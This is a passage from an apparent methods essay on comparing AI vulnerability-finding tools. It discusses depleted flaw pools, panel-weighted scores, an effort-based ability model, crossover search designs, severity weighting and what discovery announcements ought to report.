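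Panels also need updating, which changes the scores. If an evaluator replaces A with B as the reference, A's score falls from 27 to 8 and B's from 51 to 18, although neither tool has changed. The ratio between them rises from 1.9 to 2.3. If nobody updates the panel, new models will eventually find many flaws that no panel member finds, and the score can't distinguish moderately hard flaws from extremely hard ones. The simplest solution is to run the old and new panels once on the same snapshot and publish scores under both. Models with downloadable weights make the most dependable panel members, because no company can withdraw or alter them.

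A panel may also be less varied than it looks. In the Pillow experiment, one run of gpt-5-mini found 78 percent of the places GPT-5.5 flagged and 78 percent of those GPT-5.6 Sol flagged, while two runs of gpt-5-mini overlapped by 79 percent. On that task, three models from one company were hardly more varied than three runs of the same model, although the shared harness probably contributed. An evaluator can reduce the problem by averaging within each family of related models first, then across families. Suppose nine of ten panel tools use the same base model and always find a certain flaw, while the tenth never does. A simple average gives a rate of 90 percent and a weight of 0.15 bits, but averaging by family gives 50 percent and 1 bit.

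Public bug reports could replace a panel, but Atefi and colleagues had to correct for patching time before rediscovery became a fair guide to difficulty. This kind of score also rewards unusual findings, so a tool can earn many bits from trivial flaws that other tools detected but left out of their reports, or by searching an obscure part of the code that the panel ignored.

### An ability model for searches of different lengths

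The measures so far require equal effort or a common snapshot. A statistical model can combine searches that had neither, if someone has recorded the effort and the flaws present each time. One suitable formula is

P(find) = 1 − exp(−effort × exp(ability − difficulty))

It resembles the Rasch formula for test questions, but it includes effort. A tool finds a given flaw at a fixed rate per unit of effort, and that rate depends on the difference between the tool's ability and the flaw's difficulty. Doubling the effort has the same effect as adding 0.69 to the ability, since exp(0.69) is about 2. The difference in ability between two tools can therefore be expressed as an effort multiple, which is how many times as much searching the weaker tool would need to match the stronger one.

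The fit should include a flaw in a tool's record only if the flaw was in the code when that tool searched. If an evaluator counted the 55 flaws that A had removed as misses for B, the model would rate B below A. With those flaws left out of B's record, the model can still identify the remaining flaws as harder than average, because A's successes and failures are still in the data.

The next table applies the formula to each class of flaw, with one search as the unit of effort and A's ability set to zero.

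| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | −0.83 | 1.03 | 2.97 |
| Ability that explains B's rate | 0.53 | 1.22 | 1.94 |
| Effort multiple | 1.7 | 3.4 | 7.0 |

No single ability value fits B, because its advantage over A grows with difficulty. When the model is fitted to A's first search and B's search of the remaining flaws, it gives an effort multiple of about 3.4, partly because it puts A's chance of finding a hard flaw at 9 percent instead of 5. On the fresh program, A would actually need almost four searches to find the 76 flaws that B finds in one.

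Evaluators could add a term for how sharply each flaw separates strong tools from weak ones, or estimate each tool's ability separately for different types of flaw. *SecProbe* (2026) compared simpler and richer models of this kind on coding agents doing security tasks, and the agents' rankings stayed relatively stable. A simple model may therefore be enough to rank tools even when it is too crude to measure how much they differ.

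When every tool attempts every task equally often, a simple ability model doesn't change the ranking. *CWE-bench* (2026) gave each agent four attempts at each of 250 security tasks, and the fitted abilities ranked the agents in the same order as their plain success rates. The model also put agents and tasks on one scale, which showed that the best agent had less than a 50% chance of solving each of 66 tasks. The model is more useful for depleted pools, because each tool has faced a different set of flaws.

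According to *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), a fitted estimate of ability can reflect the quality of the harness and tools as well as the model, and an estimate of difficulty can reflect how strict the checking was. *Position* (2025) adds that ability in such models is a quantity defined by the formula, so reading it as an observed success rate would be a mistake. A company could also influence the result by leaving failed runs out of its effort figures, which would make its tool seem to have found the same flaws with less searching.

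### Flaws that nobody has found

Fitting the ability model requires counting the flaws each tool missed, including those that every tool missed. The table above could include these because the example states how many flaws there are. In a real program, the only known flaws would be the 55 that A found and the 25 that B found afterwards. B would then seem to have found every flaw that remained when it searched, and the estimate of its ability would be infinite.

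The evaluator therefore has to assume something about the remaining flaws. This assumption matters a lot for the hard class, where A found 1 flaw and B then found about 5.7.

| Hard flaws assumed at the start | Share A found | Share of the rest B found | Effort multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14% | 95% | 19 |
| 10 | 10% | 63% | 9.5 |
| 20 (the true number) | 5% | 30% | 7.0 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 3% | 5.8 |

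If the pool is very large, a few repairs hardly change it, and the multiple approaches the plain ratio of the counts, 5.7. If nearly all the hard flaws have already been found, B must be far better than A. The lists of finds aren't enough to tell which case applies.

Statisticians who estimate populations from overlapping lists have the same difficulty. *drpop* (2021) explains that they can learn nothing about the unseen part of a population from the lists without assuming something about how the lists depend on each other.

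Paina and colleagues had this problem when they modelled their ten runs of GPT-5.6 Luna. Their first model assumed that every finding was equally likely to be found, and it estimated that only about a hundred were left, although the last five runs had added nearly 1,800. A second model let the chances vary, but its estimate of the pool's size depended on a limit they had set for the calculation, not on the data.

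*Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) proposes the more modest aim of estimating only how many members have a chance of being caught above some threshold. For software, an evaluator could report a tool's ability on flaws that the panel finds in at least one run out of twenty, and make no claim about rarer ones. This excludes the hardest flaws, which may be the most interesting, but makes the estimates much more reliable.

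The formula also assumes that enough effort will find anything, which is false for many tools. The old version of Pillow contained 21 vulnerabilities that people disclosed later, but the scanner's early stages passed only five of them to the language model. Over ten runs the model flagged four of those five. More runs could not have found the other 16, in most cases because the scanner had no rule that pointed to the right place. The evaluator should separate the flaws such a tool can't reach from those it missed by chance, and fit the ability model only to the second group.

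### Why the measures give different ratios

The next table shows the results for the example. The last column gives the range that would contain about 95 percent of the results if someone repeated the experiment many times with the same two tools. Real uncertainty would be greater, because the ranges for the weighted scores treat the panel's rates as known, and the range for the ability model assumes that the evaluator knows the number and class of all the flaws.

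| Measure | A | B | B divided by A | Range from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counts, A first | 55 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Recall on the snapshot | 55% | 76% | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Rerun ratio or survivor yield | 12 | 25 | 2.2 | 1.3 to 3.5 |
| Weighted score, A first | 27 | 51 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Weighted score on the snapshot | 27 | 70 | 2.6 | 1.5 to 4.4 |
| Effort multiple | 1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.7 to 7 |

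Recall gives a small ratio because half the flaws are easy and both tools find nearly all of those. Even a perfect tool could find only 1.8 times as many flaws as A. The rerun ratio is larger because A's first search removed most of the easy flaws, so B's advantage on the harder ones affects the ratio more. The weighted scores increase that effect further, but when A goes first, its score includes finds from a full pool and B's doesn't. The effort multiple is largest because extra searching has diminishing returns, so A needs far more than 1.4 times the effort to find 1.4 times as many flaws.

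Which of these ratios to use depends on the purpose. A maintainer choosing a tool for well-searched code needs the rerun ratio. Someone deciding whether to buy one expensive search or several cheap ones needs the effort multiple. For a general comparison of models, recall on a snapshot is the best starting point because it depends on the fewest assumptions and varies least by chance.

The weighted scores vary so much because a few hard finds dominate them. If B had found three hard flaws instead of six, its score would drop by about 13 bits. The panel adds more uncertainty, since its ten runs would miss a flaw that each run has a 5 percent chance of finding about 60 percent of the time. Halving the standard error of an ability estimate takes about four times as many similar flaws, because the error is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information the flaws provide.

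### Severity as a separate score

A flaw's severity affects how much good it does to find it, while its difficulty is evidence of the finder's skill. Multiplying the two would measure neither, so evaluators should report a severity-weighted count alongside the other counts.

Kim and colleagues weighted each Windows flaw by the most that Microsoft's bounty programme would pay for its type. A flaw that gives an ordinary user control of the system counts for $8,000, and one that only crashes it counts for $500. By this measure, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 19 flaws are worth more ($68,000) than Grok 4.7's 25 ($57,500). GPT-6 Sol's lead over Claude Opus 5 also narrows slightly, from a factor of 2.1 in number to 1.9 in value.

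The severity labels can be wrong. The researchers compared labels from three automatic judges with those from software vendors on 30 public flaws. In all 47 wrong answers, the judges mistook a flaw that gives a user control of the system for one that only leaks information, which lowers its value from $8,000 to $2,000. When a total depends on a few expensive flaws, a person should check their labels.

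### Swapping the order of search

If two tools must search live software, evaluators can let each go first on half of it. Suppose two programs each have the same mix of 100 flaws as the example. Tool A searches program X first, and tool B searches program Y first. The maintainers repair the flaws found in these searches before the tools swap programs.

| | Program X, A first | Program Y, B first | Total |
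|---|---|---|---|
| A finds | 55 | 4 | 59 |
| B finds | 25 | 76 | 101 |

Two equally good tools would have the same total on average, because each goes first once, so depletion can't explain the large difference between A's 59 and B's 101. The first searches alone give the same comparison as a frozen snapshot, 76 flaws for B and 55 for A, but no repair has to wait for the other tool. Searching second, B found 25 more flaws and A only 4. Swapping the order also balances any hints that the repairs provide, since whichever tool goes second can look for flaws similar to those just fixed.

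The totals are a fair test of which tool is better, but their ratio, 1.7, doesn't measure how much better it is. By design, the first tool to search affects what the second can find, and the effect is unequal because B leaves much less for A than A leaves for B. Medical researchers worry about a similar effect when they give patients two treatments in different orders, because the first treatment may change the response to the second.

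The programs must also be well matched. If Y had twice as many flaws as X, B would find 152 flaws in its first search and A would find 55, so B would seem almost three times as good. Evaluators can avoid this by using many programs and choosing at random which tool starts on each. A project with only one program could divide its files at random into two halves. In the example, A would then find about 30 flaws in total and B about 51. Chance would still affect the result considerably, partly because one half may contain more flaws than the other. The difference of 21 could easily be anywhere between 4 and 38. An evaluator who used only the first searches would see A ahead about one time in ten.

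### What to report with a discovery count

All of these measures depend on information that companies often leave out of their announcements. Cost is one example. Pesoli and colleagues define the cost of a validated finding as

(cost of generating reports + cost of checking them) / (number of reports × share confirmed)

Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports for $5,000, and an expert paid $100 an hour spends an hour checking each one. If 10 percent of the reports are real, each validated finding costs $1,050, and only $50 of that is for the model. A tool that costs twice as much to run but produces half as many false reports could be much cheaper overall.

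The checklist below gives the information an outsider would need to calculate at least some of the measures. A company can publish nearly all of it without describing any unfixed flaws.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Version searched | The exact version and date, and which files the tool examined |
| Earlier searches | Which people and tools had searched that code, with how much effort, and what the maintainers had repaired |
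| Effort | Number of runs, tokens, money and hours, including runs that found nothing |
| Setup | The model, harness, tools and instructions, and any changes since the previous search |
| Checking | Who confirmed the finds, by what standard, and how many reports they rejected |
| Duplicate rule | When two reports count as one flaw, and how many flaws came up in one run, two runs and so on |
| Misses learned later | Flaws that others have since found in the same version, with updates at fixed dates such as six and twelve months |
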